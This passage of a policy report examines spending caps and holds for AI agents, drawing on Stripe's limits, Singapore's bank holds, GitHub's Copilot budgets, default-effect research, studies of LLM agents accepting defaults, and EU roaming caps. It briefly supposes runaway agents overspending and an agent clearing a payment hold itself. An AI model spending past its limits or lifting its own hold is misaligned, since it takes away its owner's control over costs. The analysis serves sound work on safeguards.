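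Stripe advises customers who want a total budget to divide it among providers. A $100 budget split evenly among eight providers allows $12.50 for each. That would pay for a $10 database plan but not a $49 one, even if the other seven providers charged nothing.

A shared limit would work better, and Stripe is in a good position to enforce one. Stripe sees all the charges, while each hosting company sees only its own $100, which looks harmless. Stripe's tool already adds up the charges in *projects spend*, so Stripe could refuse any charge that took the total past $100. The limit still wouldn't cover usage that providers hadn't yet billed or anything the agent bought outside Stripe.

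When services share one limit, a runaway AI service could use up the whole budget and cause the payment for a database to fail. Customers would therefore still need separate limits within the total, such as $40 for AI models out of a $100 budget.

### Other ways to limit an agent's payments

Stripe Issuing, which lets businesses create their own payment cards, already limits each new card to a total of $500 a day across sellers if the business doesn't set a limit. The table compares this default with Stripe Projects for an agent that buys from eight providers within one monthly limit period.

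| | Stripe Projects | Stripe Issuing |
|---|---|---|
| Default limit | $100 a month | $500 a day |
| What the limit covers | Charges from one provider | All charges to one card |
| Most the agent can spend in one day | $800 | $500 |
| Most it can spend in 30 days | $800 | $15,000 |

The daily limit protects better against a single night of runaway spending, while the monthly limits protect far better against gradual overspending. A shared budget with both a daily and a monthly limit would cover both cases. Stripe says its running total for a card can be up to 30 seconds late, whereas cloud billing data can take hours.

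Businesses can also limit a card to certain kinds of seller. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of a travel agent's card that works only at airlines and hotels. Such a limit would stop some absurd purchases, but an agent that needs one cloud provider could still use the card at other companies in the same category.

The card networks' schemes for agents require the cardholder to approve the agent's spending with a one-time code or a passkey (a login stored on the cardholder's device), according to Basis Theory, a company that manages payment credentials. Stripe's tokens don't require this step. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that Stripe has extended its tokens to work with those of Visa and Mastercard, so Stripe may be able to offer a similar check.

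Basis Theory also shows that a shared budget is feasible. It lets a customer set one allowance across several payment systems and deducts from the balance each time it issues a credential. If an agent with a $300 allowance requested eight $100 credentials at the same time, it would get three.

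## Singapore's bank holds on sudden large transfers

Some banks automatically pause unusual payments, whereas cloud anomaly alerts don't stop spending. Since 15 October 2025, Singapore's largest retail banks have held or refused payments that would quickly drain a large personal account. Scam losses in Singapore have fallen, but at least part of the fall came before the rule took effect.

### How the hold works

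According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the rule covers current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000 (about US$39,000). If a payment, together with withdrawals over the past 24 hours, would take out more than half the balance, the bank holds the payment for 24 hours or rejects it, and treats later payments from the account the same way.

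Suppose a customer has S$80,000 and sends S$30,000 at 9 a.m. The payment goes through because it is less than half of the balance. At 3 p.m. they try to send another S$15,000, which would bring the total to S$45,000, or 56% of the original balance. The bank holds the second payment until 3 p.m. the next day. If a scammer was behind both payments, the customer has still lost the first S$30,000.

The rule covers personal accounts, including joint ones, at DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC, Maybank and Standard Chartered. It applies to payments made online or in an app, but not to cash withdrawals. The banks exempt recurring standing instructions, direct debits and bill payments to organisations they recognise. CIMB, which is not one of these seven banks, describes a similar hold in *Enhanced fraud surveillance measures may impact your transactions*.

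The bank notifies the customer immediately in the same app or website. It releases a held payment after 24 hours unless the customer cancels it first. To send the money sooner, the customer has to verify the payment at a branch, at an ATM or by phone, depending on the bank. If the bank rejects the payment, the customer has to verify it and send it again.

The hold is stricter than a default because customers can't opt out, according to OCBC's *Safety and Security*. They also can't approve recipients in advance, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). That makes sense for scams, since a scammer who can talk a victim into emptying their account could probably also talk them into switching off the hold.

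The banks also have a financial reason to hold payments. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, drew up the Shared Responsibility Framework with the telecoms regulator. The framework covers certain phishing scams, in which a thief tricks someone into revealing their login details. If the thief rapidly drains a large account and the bank neither blocks nor holds the payments, the bank must repay the victim in full, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Banks to have real-time fraud detection from mid-2025*.

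### The wait after a new device or token

The framework also requires a waiting period of at least 12 hours after someone activates a digital token (the feature in a banking app that approves payments) or logs in on a new device. During that time, the customer can't make high-risk changes. Mondaq's *Combatting payment account fraud* lists adding a new payee and changing contact details as examples.

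The 12-hour wait targets a common sequence in account theft. A thief who has stolen a login sets up their own phone, adds an account to receive the money and changes the contact details so that the victim gets no warnings. The wait gives the victim time to see the bank's alert about the new device, even if the thief starts at midnight. It causes honest customers little inconvenience, because most people rarely change phones.

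### Losses, stopped payments and complaints

The table uses figures from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* and *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. The middle column is the 2025 total minus the first-half figure, and is approximate because the police revise their figures.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
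| All scam losses | S$500.2 million | S$412.9 million | S$410.6 million |
| Phishing losses | S$30.0 million | S$9.9 million | S$9.6 million |

Phishing losses fell by about two thirds, but the October rule can't explain all of that drop. At the earlier rate of S$5 million a month, losses would have passed S$17 million by mid-October. The total for the half-year was only S$9.9 million, so losses must have fallen by more than 40% before the rule began. An earlier version of the hold may explain part of that earlier drop. From 16 June 2025, banks had to watch for phishing scammers rapidly draining accounts, according to Fintech News Singapore. The October rule extended the safeguard to all digital transactions.

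Several other anti-scam measures took effect at around the same time. From July 2025, police could order banks to restrict the accounts of victims who refused to believe they were being scammed. In October, the authorities began restricting banking and phone services for people who had let scammers use their accounts or SIM cards. Banks replaced text-message passwords for many card payments. At the end of December, courts gained the power to sentence scammers to caning. By June 2026, about 589,000 customers had also protected close to S$49 billion with Money Lock, an opt-in feature that blocks digital access to part of their savings.

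Some of the figures are consistent with the hold helping. Cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, compared with 14.4% for all scam cases. But about 70% of cases in early 2026 involved less than S$5,000, and the hold applies only when more than S$25,000 is leaving an account. Scammers can also avoid it. Police reported at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims handed over gold bars, apparently because scammers wanted to get around tighter controls (The Star, *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025*, 2026).

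MAS and the banks don't seem to have published how many payments the rule has stopped. The banks' association credits its members' security measures with preventing S$78 million in losses in the first seven months of 2025, before the October rule. Police say they and their partners prevented at least S$348 million in losses over the whole year. About S$72 million of that came from 1,266 interventions, roughly S$57,000 each, with people banks had referred after suspicious transfers. In these cases somebody contacted the victim, which doesn't happen with a hold alone.

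There is no published count of complaints about holds either. Chor (2026), in *Fraud, scam claims against S’pore financial firms rise for third year*, reports 1,515 claims from Singapore's financial disputes centre, but these concern fraud and scams. Two newspaper readers complained about delays, and one asked banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own accounts at other banks. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025) replied in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response* that banks can't check who owns an account at another bank, and that scammers sometimes move money between a victim's own accounts first.

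The closest thing to a false-positive rate is the MAS chairman's statement to parliament that a "substantial number" of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate (Gan, 2026, *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*).

### Britain's power to delay payments

Britain gave its banks a more flexible power in October 2024. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, a bank can delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days, rather than having to complete it by the end of the next business day. The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer, and it normally has to explain the delay. It can choose whether to use the power, which isn't tied to a particular balance or percentage.

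A British bank has to judge each payment, so if its judgement is good, it should stop fewer legitimate payments than a bank in Singapore. Singapore's rule is cruder but easier to predict, so someone about to pay a deposit on a flat can anticipate a possible hold and send the money a day early.

The two countries also differ on who pays when a bank delays an honest payment. British banks must compensate customers for any interest and late fees the delay causes. Singapore's banks keep paying interest on the held money, but they advise customers to plan ahead to avoid fees, which suggests that customers pay those themselves. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. British banks therefore have a financial reason to avoid both missing fraud and delaying honest payments, while Singapore's framework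 penalises banks only for failing to act.

### False positives in a million payments

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate detector holds mostly honest payments. In this hypothetical example, 100 of one million payments are fraudulent. The detector catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
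| Held | 90 | About 5,000 | About 5,090 |
| Let through | 10 | About 994,900 | About 994,910 |

Only one held payment in 57 is fraudulent. Catching every fraud would raise the number caught from 90 to 100. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help honest customers far more, since it would reduce false alarms from 5,000 to 1,000.

The original detector could still be worth using. If each fraud would have cost S$25,000 and every victim cancelled in time, the holds would save S$2.25 million, or S$450 for each honest payment delayed. A day's delay usually costs a bank customer much less than that. But many victims won't cancel, because they still believe the scammer. If only one in five cancelled, the holds would save S$90 per delayed payment, which is probably still more than the delay costs.

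The same calculation looks worse for agents. Suppose the detector pauses 5,000 agents that are working normally and 90 runaway agents, saving $2,000 on each runaway. The total saving is $180,000, or $36 for each agent paused by mistake. An online shop that goes down overnight could easily lose more than that. Providers would therefore need a much lower false-positive rate than banks, or a pause that does less damage.

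### Who confirms a hold on an agent

Singapore designed its hold for personal savings. The framework behind it excludes accounts used for business, according to MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, but many agents run inside businesses. A person can usually wait a day for a transfer, while an automated service may fail within seconds if the provider refuses its requests.

A provider also has to decide what happens if nobody replies. Singapore's banks release a held payment after 24 hours, so they don't need to speak to every customer. If a provider did the same for an agent stuck in a loop, the agent could start spending again while its owner was on holiday. But if the provider waited for an answer, a mistaken hold at midnight could keep a working service offline until morning.

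A better compromise is to hold only the unusual activity, much as banks let regular bills through. Google could have done this for the Mexican firm that normally spent $180 a month on Gemini, or about $6 a day, by limiting its key to a rate of $12 a day while waiting for an answer. Over an eight-hour night, the thief would have cost the firm at most $4, compared with about $13,700 at the actual rate. The firm's own application might not have worked properly, since it would have shared the allowance with the thief.

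Asking for confirmation should work better for agents than for scams in one respect, because the owner of a runaway agent often doesn't know about the spending. The DN42 operator would probably have refused a second copy of the servers if AWS had asked. But in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves, so asking them whether they meant to pay wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem.

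The question has to reach a person, though, because an agent might clear the hold itself. Second-factor approval, which suits changes to a spending cap, would work here too. A provider could also let customers name a second person to contact, ideally in another time zone. Singapore's state pension fund already lets members name up to two people to receive copies of important notices.

The timing of a hold matters more for computing than for bank transfers. When a bank holds a transfer, the money is still in the account, so cancelling the transfer stops the whole payment. Computing an agent has already used can't be returned, although the provider can waive the charge. A bank also sees the full amount of a transfer before sending it, while an agent may spend the same sum through thousands of small calls. A provider would have to add up the estimated cost of those calls as they arrive and hold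 later calls.

The 12-hour wait would be easier to copy. A provider could let a new key do ordinary work immediately but block it for 12 hours from raising spending limits or renting large servers. This wouldn't have stopped the thieves in the $14,000 Bedrock case, since they used the agency's existing keys. The provider would also need to start the wait when someone uses an existing key on an unfamiliar machine, as banks do when a customer logs in on a new device. Companies that replace their keys every hour for security would need an exception, since none of their keys would reach 12 hours old. For them, the provider could count the 12 hours from the creation of the role that issues the keys.

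## Experiments on how far defaults stick

Singapore's banks don't let customers switch off the hold on large transfers, but customers can remove most spending caps. A cap only protects people who keep it, so its usefulness depends on how many do. Researchers have tested how often people keep defaults for pensions, donations, shopping and many other choices, though apparently not for spending caps. Defaults often have a large effect, but its size varies widely and can shrink over time.

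### Why people keep a default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three usual explanations, which they call ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease means keeping the default takes no work. A customer who wants a different cap has to find the billing page, choose an amount and save it. Endorsement means people read a default as advice, so a new Gemini customer may take the $250 cap as Google's view of a sensible budget. Endowment means people treat the default as something they already have and compare the alternatives with it. People tend to feel losses more than gains, so a customer who starts with a cap may keep it to avoid losing protection, and one who starts without a cap may not add one because it would take away some freedom.

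Endorsement depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them. This should help spending caps, because customers have less reason to suspect a default that loses the provider revenue than one that lets charges run on.

To test the three explanations, two coders rated how strongly each one was likely to apply in several dozen studies. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment seemed stronger, while ease made no detectable difference. But few of the studies varied the effort of opting out much, so this result doesn't show that effort is unimportant. Governments and companies vary it a lot. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement. A provider can likewise let customers lift a cap with one click or make them write to support.

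### The average effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83.

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread within a group. If the results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.68 puts the average person in the opt-out group above about 75% of the opt-in group. In the studies with yes-or-no outcomes, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points. If 20 in 100 customers would turn on a spending cap themselves, an effect of that size would leave 47 with one when the cap is the default.

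The true figure for spending caps could be very different. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten no clear effect and two a clear negative one. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and somewhat less well for environmental choices. Buying cloud services is closer to a consumer purchase, which is mildly encouraging.

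Time pressure may explain some of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments in which people decided whether to donate to a charity or service organisation. In the first, 122 people could give away an extra ten cents they had just earned. Some later participants had only two seconds to choose. The default made the most difference when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. The paper also describes a study of parents deciding whether to vaccinate their sons against HPV, in which fewer agreed when vaccination was the default (52%) than when it wasn't (75%).

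This suggests that someone who opens a cloud account in two minutes to try an idea will probably keep whatever cap it comes with. A company that spends a week reviewing its settings is more likely to choose its own cap, but it also needs a default less.

### The dispute over publication bias

Studies that find nothing are harder to publish, so an average of published results can be too high. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined a much wider set of studies on nudges, which change how people see a choice while leaving all the options open. They reported an average effect of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method estimates how much more likely some results are to be published, checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, and gives most weight to the models that best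 fit the data.

| Type of nudge | Average effect (d) | After correction | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Changes to the structure of a choice | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

The reply's title overstates the case against defaults, which belong to the group of nudges that change the structure of a choice. Maier and colleagues call the evidence for that group undecided. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study with several results, the group's corrected effect rose to 0.23, with weak evidence that it is real. The evidence against information nudges is much stronger. Spending alerts are a kind of information nudge, although an email about a $6,000 bill is presumably harder to ignore than a menu label.

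Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their own data for bias. The test suggested that some studies with large effects, rather than small ones, were missing, and filling the gaps raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution, because such tests are less reliable when results vary this much. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also disagreed with Mertens and colleagues' reading of the evidence. If effects are as inconsistent as their title suggests, applying a single average to spending caps seems risky.

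Still, a default has an advantage over most nudges because it decides the outcome for people who do nothing. Predicting that requires no theory of psychology. It is less certain how defaults affect people who do look at their settings, and what happens later.

### Automatic pension enrolment

Pensions provide the best evidence on what happens later. In a 2001 study, Madrian and Shea found that 86% of new employees participated in a retirement plan when their employer enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. Many governments and employers have since adopted automatic enrolment.

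Some of that gap closes without automatic enrolment, because many employees who don't join at first join later. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows employees hired before their company began automatic enrolment. About 25% had joined the plan after one month, 55% after two months and 80% after 20 months.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on savings over a longer period. The study compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine American firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, with 55,937 hired in the year before. It estimated that saving rose by an average of 0.6% of income, where earlier methods would have put the increase at 2.6%.

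They give four main reasons for the difference:

1. Employees without the default raised their own contributions over time and caught up.
2. Many employees opted out of the automatic increases. Across 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.
3. Many left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions.
4. People who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

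Nine firms is a small sample, and the acceptance rates may be unusually low. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 63% of employees had accepted the increases after one year. Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates of the increases may have been more noticeable in their sample. Their estimates stayed well below the older ones even with Vanguard's higher rates.

Some of this probably carries over to spending caps. Customers without a cap may add one after their first alarming charge, much as employees without automatic enrolment eventually join the plan. Customers can also leave a cap in place and avoid it by moving their work to an account or provider that doesn't have one. If noticeable dates prompt people to reconsider a default, customers will surely reconsider a cap that has just taken down their website.

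The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a pension default has to last for decades to make much difference to someone's retirement, while a cap only has to be on when something goes wrong. If beginners make their worst mistakes in the first few months, a default that lasts a year could prevent most of the damage, even if everybody removed it afterwards.

### Security defaults and GitHub's $0 budgets

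Google has enrolled users automatically in two-step login, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, and Microsoft offers business customers a set of login protections called security defaults. These defaults are only a rough guide to how long customers would keep a spending cap. People have little reason to remove an extra login step, because it takes a few seconds and rarely stops anyone from working, whereas a cap has no effect for months and then stops everything at once. The number of break-ins is also a poor measure of whether customers keep a login default, since it depends on which accounts the company enrolled and how often thieves try to break into them.

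GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software code, provides a closer case. Its coding assistant, Copilot, includes a monthly allowance of "premium requests", which use more computing power than ordinary ones. In June 2025, GitHub set the default limit on spending beyond the allowance at $0 (GitHub, 2025), so customers couldn't be charged for extra requests unless they chose a higher limit.

The $0 default lasted about two months for businesses. In August, GitHub replaced the automatic $0 budget with a policy that allowed extra charges by default and blocked them if set to "disabled" (*Premium request overage policy is generally available for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2025). In September, GitHub said it would also delete businesses' existing $0 budgets (*Upcoming removal of Copilot premium request $0 budgets*, 2025), and it began doing so on 2 December. Businesses that wanted to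 keep blocking charges had to set the policy to "disabled". Individual customers on the Pro and Pro+ plans kept their $0 default.

GitHub's main reason was convenience. It planned to bill each of its AI tools separately, so a business that wanted to block all extra charges would have needed a new $0 budget for every tool. A single switch is simpler, but GitHub could have set it to "disabled" for every business with a $0 budget, which would have been just as simple and kept the block in place. Instead, a business that ignored the announcements could start being charged. GitHub promised to email account owners when it removed the budget, but by then charges could already begin.

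A business might prefer the new default because losing its main tool on the 20th of the month may cost a team of 500 developers far more than the extra charges. GitHub had a financial motive too. When it announced a move to usage-based billing, GitHub (2026) explained that customers could pay the same for a quick question as for an agent's coding session of several hours, and that it had absorbed much of the difference in its own costs.

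Neither 2025 announcement gives the number of businesses that still had a $0 budget, the number that chose to keep a block, or the extra revenue. Even with those figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of the default from the effects of growing agent use and new tools. The case is therefore little evidence of how long customers keep a cap. It shows that a provider can remove a customer's cap, apparently even one that a business had set to $0 on purpose.

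GitHub later added some controls back. In June 2026, it made per-user budgets available to organisations (GitHub, 2026). It also said it might limit individuals' extra spending based on their usage patterns, billing history and whether they had verified their account, an approach that resembles Google's tiers for Gemini.

### How agents respond to defaults

All the experiments so far were on people, but an agent may open the account instead. With Stripe Projects, for example, a customer can approve the connection without ever seeing the new provider's billing page. The effort of changing a setting doesn't deter an agent, but the agent may treat a prefilled value as advice or even as an instruction.

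*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) tested 14 language models on a game that other researchers had designed for people. Each round showed a table of baskets containing hidden prizes. The player could spend two points to reveal a number in the table, or choose a basket straight away. In half the rounds, the game first offered one basket as the default, which the player could accept or decline.

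| Player | How often it chose the default basket |
|---|---|
| People, when the game didn't offer a default | 51% |
| People, when it did | 88% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% |
| GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not significantly different from people |

Accepting the default was often sensible, because the default was the basket with the most prizes. People's average score rose from 161 to 175 points when they had a default. A separate version of the game suggested a basket at random, which makes it a better test of blind obedience. People took an early suggestion 35% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting.

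The models accepted defaults less often when they reasoned more. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting. On its medium setting, it accepted the default less often than people did, but cost roughly 100 times as much to run. A customer who runs an agent as cheaply as possible may therefore get one that accepts whatever billing settings it finds.

Models respond to defaults differently. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro normally declined the default at the start of each round but then usually chose the same basket anyway.

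*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to a sign-up page. The researchers sent 3,600 agents, built on six models, to a simulated online grocery shop, where each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. In one version, the shop preselected one product in each pair. The researchers varied which one, so an agent that ignored the default would keep it 50% of the time on average. Agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning turned off and 86% with high reasoning.

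The models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 48% of defaults, down from 84%, so the default had practically no effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the default every time.

Reasoning didn't protect the agents from every kind of influence. They chose a product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. A billing page that described "no cap" as the most popular choice might have a similar effect on an agent. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that in web shopping, nudges moved people's choices by about 10 percentage points, while prices, ratings or nudges moved some models' choices by more than 90 points.

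The wording around a default can matter as much as the choice of model. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models on two games about shared resources. In one, the model chose how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a common pool. The researchers pre-filled a number and measured how much this raised the probability that the model would choose it.

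In that game, the average increase was 70 percentage points when the text said the value "has been pre-filled" and the model could keep it or choose another. It was 42 points when the text told the model to select whatever number it preferred. Single models could change far more, as when Llama 3.3 had a 99% probability of choosing a default of 18 tokens under a neutral wording and almost none under the permissive one. The test covered only one decision per model in each game, ran the GPT models with reasoning turned off, and excluded Claude and Gemini because the method needed access to the models' probabilities.

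Together, these experiments suggest that agents will usually leave a provider's billing settings unchanged during sign-up. This makes the choice between opt-in and opt-out caps more important, since an agent that keeps an opt-out cap will just as readily leave an opt-in cap off. The opt-in caps at AWS, Google Cloud and OpenAI may therefore reach even fewer customers as agents open more of the accounts. A provider could avoid this by asking the customer for a monthly budget before activating the agent's account. The agent could pass on the question, but the paying customer should answer it.

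None of these experiments tested what an agent does when a default prevents it from finishing its task. The agents could keep a preselected brand of pasta and still finish their shopping, but a spending cap can stop an agent in the middle of a job. Even if agents usually accept a default limit at sign-up, that is no reason to let them change it later.

### What this predicts for spending caps

Small customers will probably keep a default cap. They tend to set up accounts quickly, may never return to the billing page, and rarely run into a reasonable cap. It also helps that many would choose a cap if asked. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, whether a nudge works depends partly on whether people already wanted the option it favours.

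Growing firms are different because they will reach the cap. An engineer whose site is down will remove the cap as fast as possible and may never restore it. The table shows how these removals could accumulate, assuming that half of the customers who reach a cap remove it and none restore it. The rates are invented for illustration.

| | Hobbyists | Growing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who reach the cap each year | 10% | 60% |
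| Still have a cap after one year | 95% | 70% |
| Still have a cap after five years | 77% | 17% |

If these rates are roughly right, a provider could truthfully report that most of its customers keep their caps even though most of its fast-growing customers have none. Providers should therefore publish the share of customers who keep a cap separately for those who have reached it and those who haven't.

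A firm with good monitoring and someone on call may be better off without a spending cap. It is more worrying when a firm means to remove the cap for an afternoon and forgets to restore it. Its next runaway agent could then spend without limit, and the firm has more to lose than it did when it was small and had a cap.

Providers could prevent much of this by changing what happens when a customer lifts a cap. Willison's checkbox would seem to remove the cap until the customer restores it, and mobile customers in the EU can opt out of their roaming cap in a similar way. A provider could instead offer a higher cap first, say three times the old one, and make "no cap" a separate choice. It could also make any removal expire after a month unless the customer renews it. A firm that forgot about the cap would then get it back, at a level based on its current spending. The provider would need to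 warn the firm well before the cap returned to avoid causing a second outage.

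## Mobile roaming caps in the EU and Canada

Under EU rules, a traveller's mobile data stops at about €50 a month unless the customer asks to continue. Regulators treat that permission as ending with the billing period, so operators must then restore the cap. The limit has applied by default since July 2010, and Canada introduced similar caps in 2013. Both cases show that a government can make a default spending cap work for years. But the EU rule exempts machines, which are the closest thing on a mobile network to an unattended agent.

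### How the €50 limit works

Roaming is the use of a phone on another operator's network, usually abroad. In 2009 the European Union adopted a rule to prevent "bill shock", an unexpectedly large phone bill. Operators had to offer a spending limit on roaming data from 1 March 2010. From 1 July 2010 they had to apply a default limit to every customer who hadn't chosen a different one. The default must be close to but not above €50 a month before VAT. Customers can choose another limit or none, and operators must make the change for free within one working day.

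The current version is a 2022 regulation, published by the Council of the European Union. It works in four steps:

1. When charges reach 80% of the limit, or €40 on a €50 limit, the operator sends a warning to the customer's device.
2. At the limit, the operator sends another message with the price of further data and instructions for continuing.
3. If the customer doesn't reply as instructed, the operator must immediately stop both the service and the charges.
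4. If the customer continues and spends more than €100 in the month, the operator must send a further message and stop again if there is no reply.

The third step makes this a hard cap. The operator also seems to pay for any overrun, because it has to stop charging when it stops the service. BEREC's *Retail Roaming Guidelines* (2026), from the EU body of telecoms regulators, confirm that charging should stop at the limit unless the customer has asked to continue. With Google Cloud's spend caps, by contrast, the customer pays for any overrun.

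Some details are better than their cloud equivalents. Operators must add up charges across all the countries a customer visits in a month, so someone who visits five countries has one €50 limit, whereas Stripe Projects would in effect give them five. BEREC also encourages operators to preserve half-finished downloads and to slow the connection for a while before cutting it, which gives the customer time to reply.

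The €100 step is new in the 2022 regulation. A 2021 draft from the Council of the European Union set it at €200. The European Commission's *Review of the roaming market* (2025) calls the step a second automatic cut-off, while BEREC's guidelines mention only a notification. The regulation's wording supports the Commission, since the duty to stop follows both messages. But the regulation doesn't require a further message after €100, so a customer who agrees twice has no default protection for the rest of the month.

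The Commission's review also describes the limit before 2022 as opt-in, which appears to be a mistake. The 2009 rule and its 2012 replacement both applied the limit to customers who had made no choice.

### Outside the EU, at sea and near borders

At first the limit covered only travel within the EU. In its next roaming regulation, the European Union (2012) extended it to trips elsewhere, where data cost much more. The extension excluded countries where the local network doesn't let the customer's operator monitor usage in real time. There, the operator must text customers on arrival to warn them that the limit isn't available. Billing lag therefore leaves customers without a cap in some of the places where they need it most.

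The EU's price caps also don't apply to the onboard networks of ships and aircraft, which connect phones by satellite and which a phone can join automatically. Near the EU's outer borders, a phone may pick up a network in a neighbouring non-EU country while its owner is at home. In both cases the owner hasn't decided to buy anything, much like the owner of an agent that starts using a new paid service.

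Complaints about these problems were rising before the 2022 regulation. BEREC (2019) reported more complaints than in 2018 about accidental roaming on non-EU networks and about roaming on planes and ships. In *Extending the EU's roaming rules* (2021), the European consumer organisation BEUC asked for more effective protection in both situations, such as cut-off limits. The €50 limit already formally applied outside the EU, so the request suggests it had gaps in practice.

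The 2022 regulation extended the limit to networks on ships and aircraft. Operators must also text customers each time their phones connect to one of these networks. According to BEREC, however, the limit still depends on real-time monitoring.

According to a 2010 guide from EUbusiness, operators also didn't have to warn customers whose bundle covered calls, texts and data for one monthly fee, with no specific limit on data. A similar gap led to the $30,000 Bedrock bill, because the customer's monitor didn't cover the way AWS charged for Claude.

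### Separating the cap from cheaper roaming

Roaming complaints in the EU are now rare. In 2023, according to the European Commission, most national regulators received fewer than 50, and even those in the most populous countries received fewer than 300. But the EU also cut roaming prices sharply, which probably explains most of the improvement.

The table shows how much data a customer could use before reaching €50. The first three rows use the maximum prices under the EU's standard data tariff. The last row uses the 2026 maximum surcharge for customers who exceed their roaming allowance, and leaves out any domestic charge.

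| Date | Maximum price before VAT | Data for €50 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | €0.70 per megabyte | 71 megabytes |
| July 2013 | €0.45 per megabyte | 111 megabytes |
| July 2014 | €0.20 per megabyte | 250 megabytes |
| 2026 | €1.10 per gigabyte | About 45 gigabytes |

Since June 2017, most people have paid nothing extra to use their phones elsewhere in the EU, as long as they stay within fair-use limits. Only 4.65% of roaming customers reached those limits in the third quarter of 2024, and they would have had to use another 45 gigabytes to incur €50 in surcharges. The EU could probably abolish the €50 cap for travel inside its borders without many travellers noticing.

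The change in roaming data use also suggests that prices mattered. Use rose fivefold in the first year after surcharges ended, although the default cap had been in place for seven years. A cap protects people from a €2,000 bill, but they may still limit their use to avoid spending €50.

The cap's design still limited the monthly bill for customers who never replied to the messages, and in 2012 an ordinary phone could use 71 megabytes by accident. It is uncertain how many customers reached the cap, and how many agreed to continue without thinking.

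Complaint figures are a poor guide to either. BEREC's *Report on Transparency and Comparability* (2021) found that 76% of the national regulators that responded had received complaints about roaming. The figure counts a regulator with one complaint the same as one with hundreds, and it includes complaints unrelated to spending.

The most useful figure would be the share of customers who raised or removed their limit, especially among those who had reached it, since they are the ones with a reason to remove it. BEREC's latest benchmark report (2026) has 88 charts, including several on the kinds of limit operators offer and how they explain them, but none shows that share.

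Official studies have concentrated on free roaming. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report Annexes* (2021), for example, estimates what consumers gained from it. A better test of the cap would be to compare bills for travel outside the EU just before and after July 2012, when the limit first applied there. The EU didn't regulate roaming prices there, so a sudden fall in bills above €50 would be good evidence that the cap worked. Operators could still check this if they have kept their billing records.

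### The exemption for machines

The 2009 rule made no exception for machines, but the 2012 and 2022 regulations don't require operators to apply the limit to "machine-to-machine devices that use mobile data communication", such as smart meters and vehicle trackers. The EU's definition of machine-to-machine communication also covers data transfers between software applications "with limited or no human interaction", which describes the work of an AI agent fairly well.

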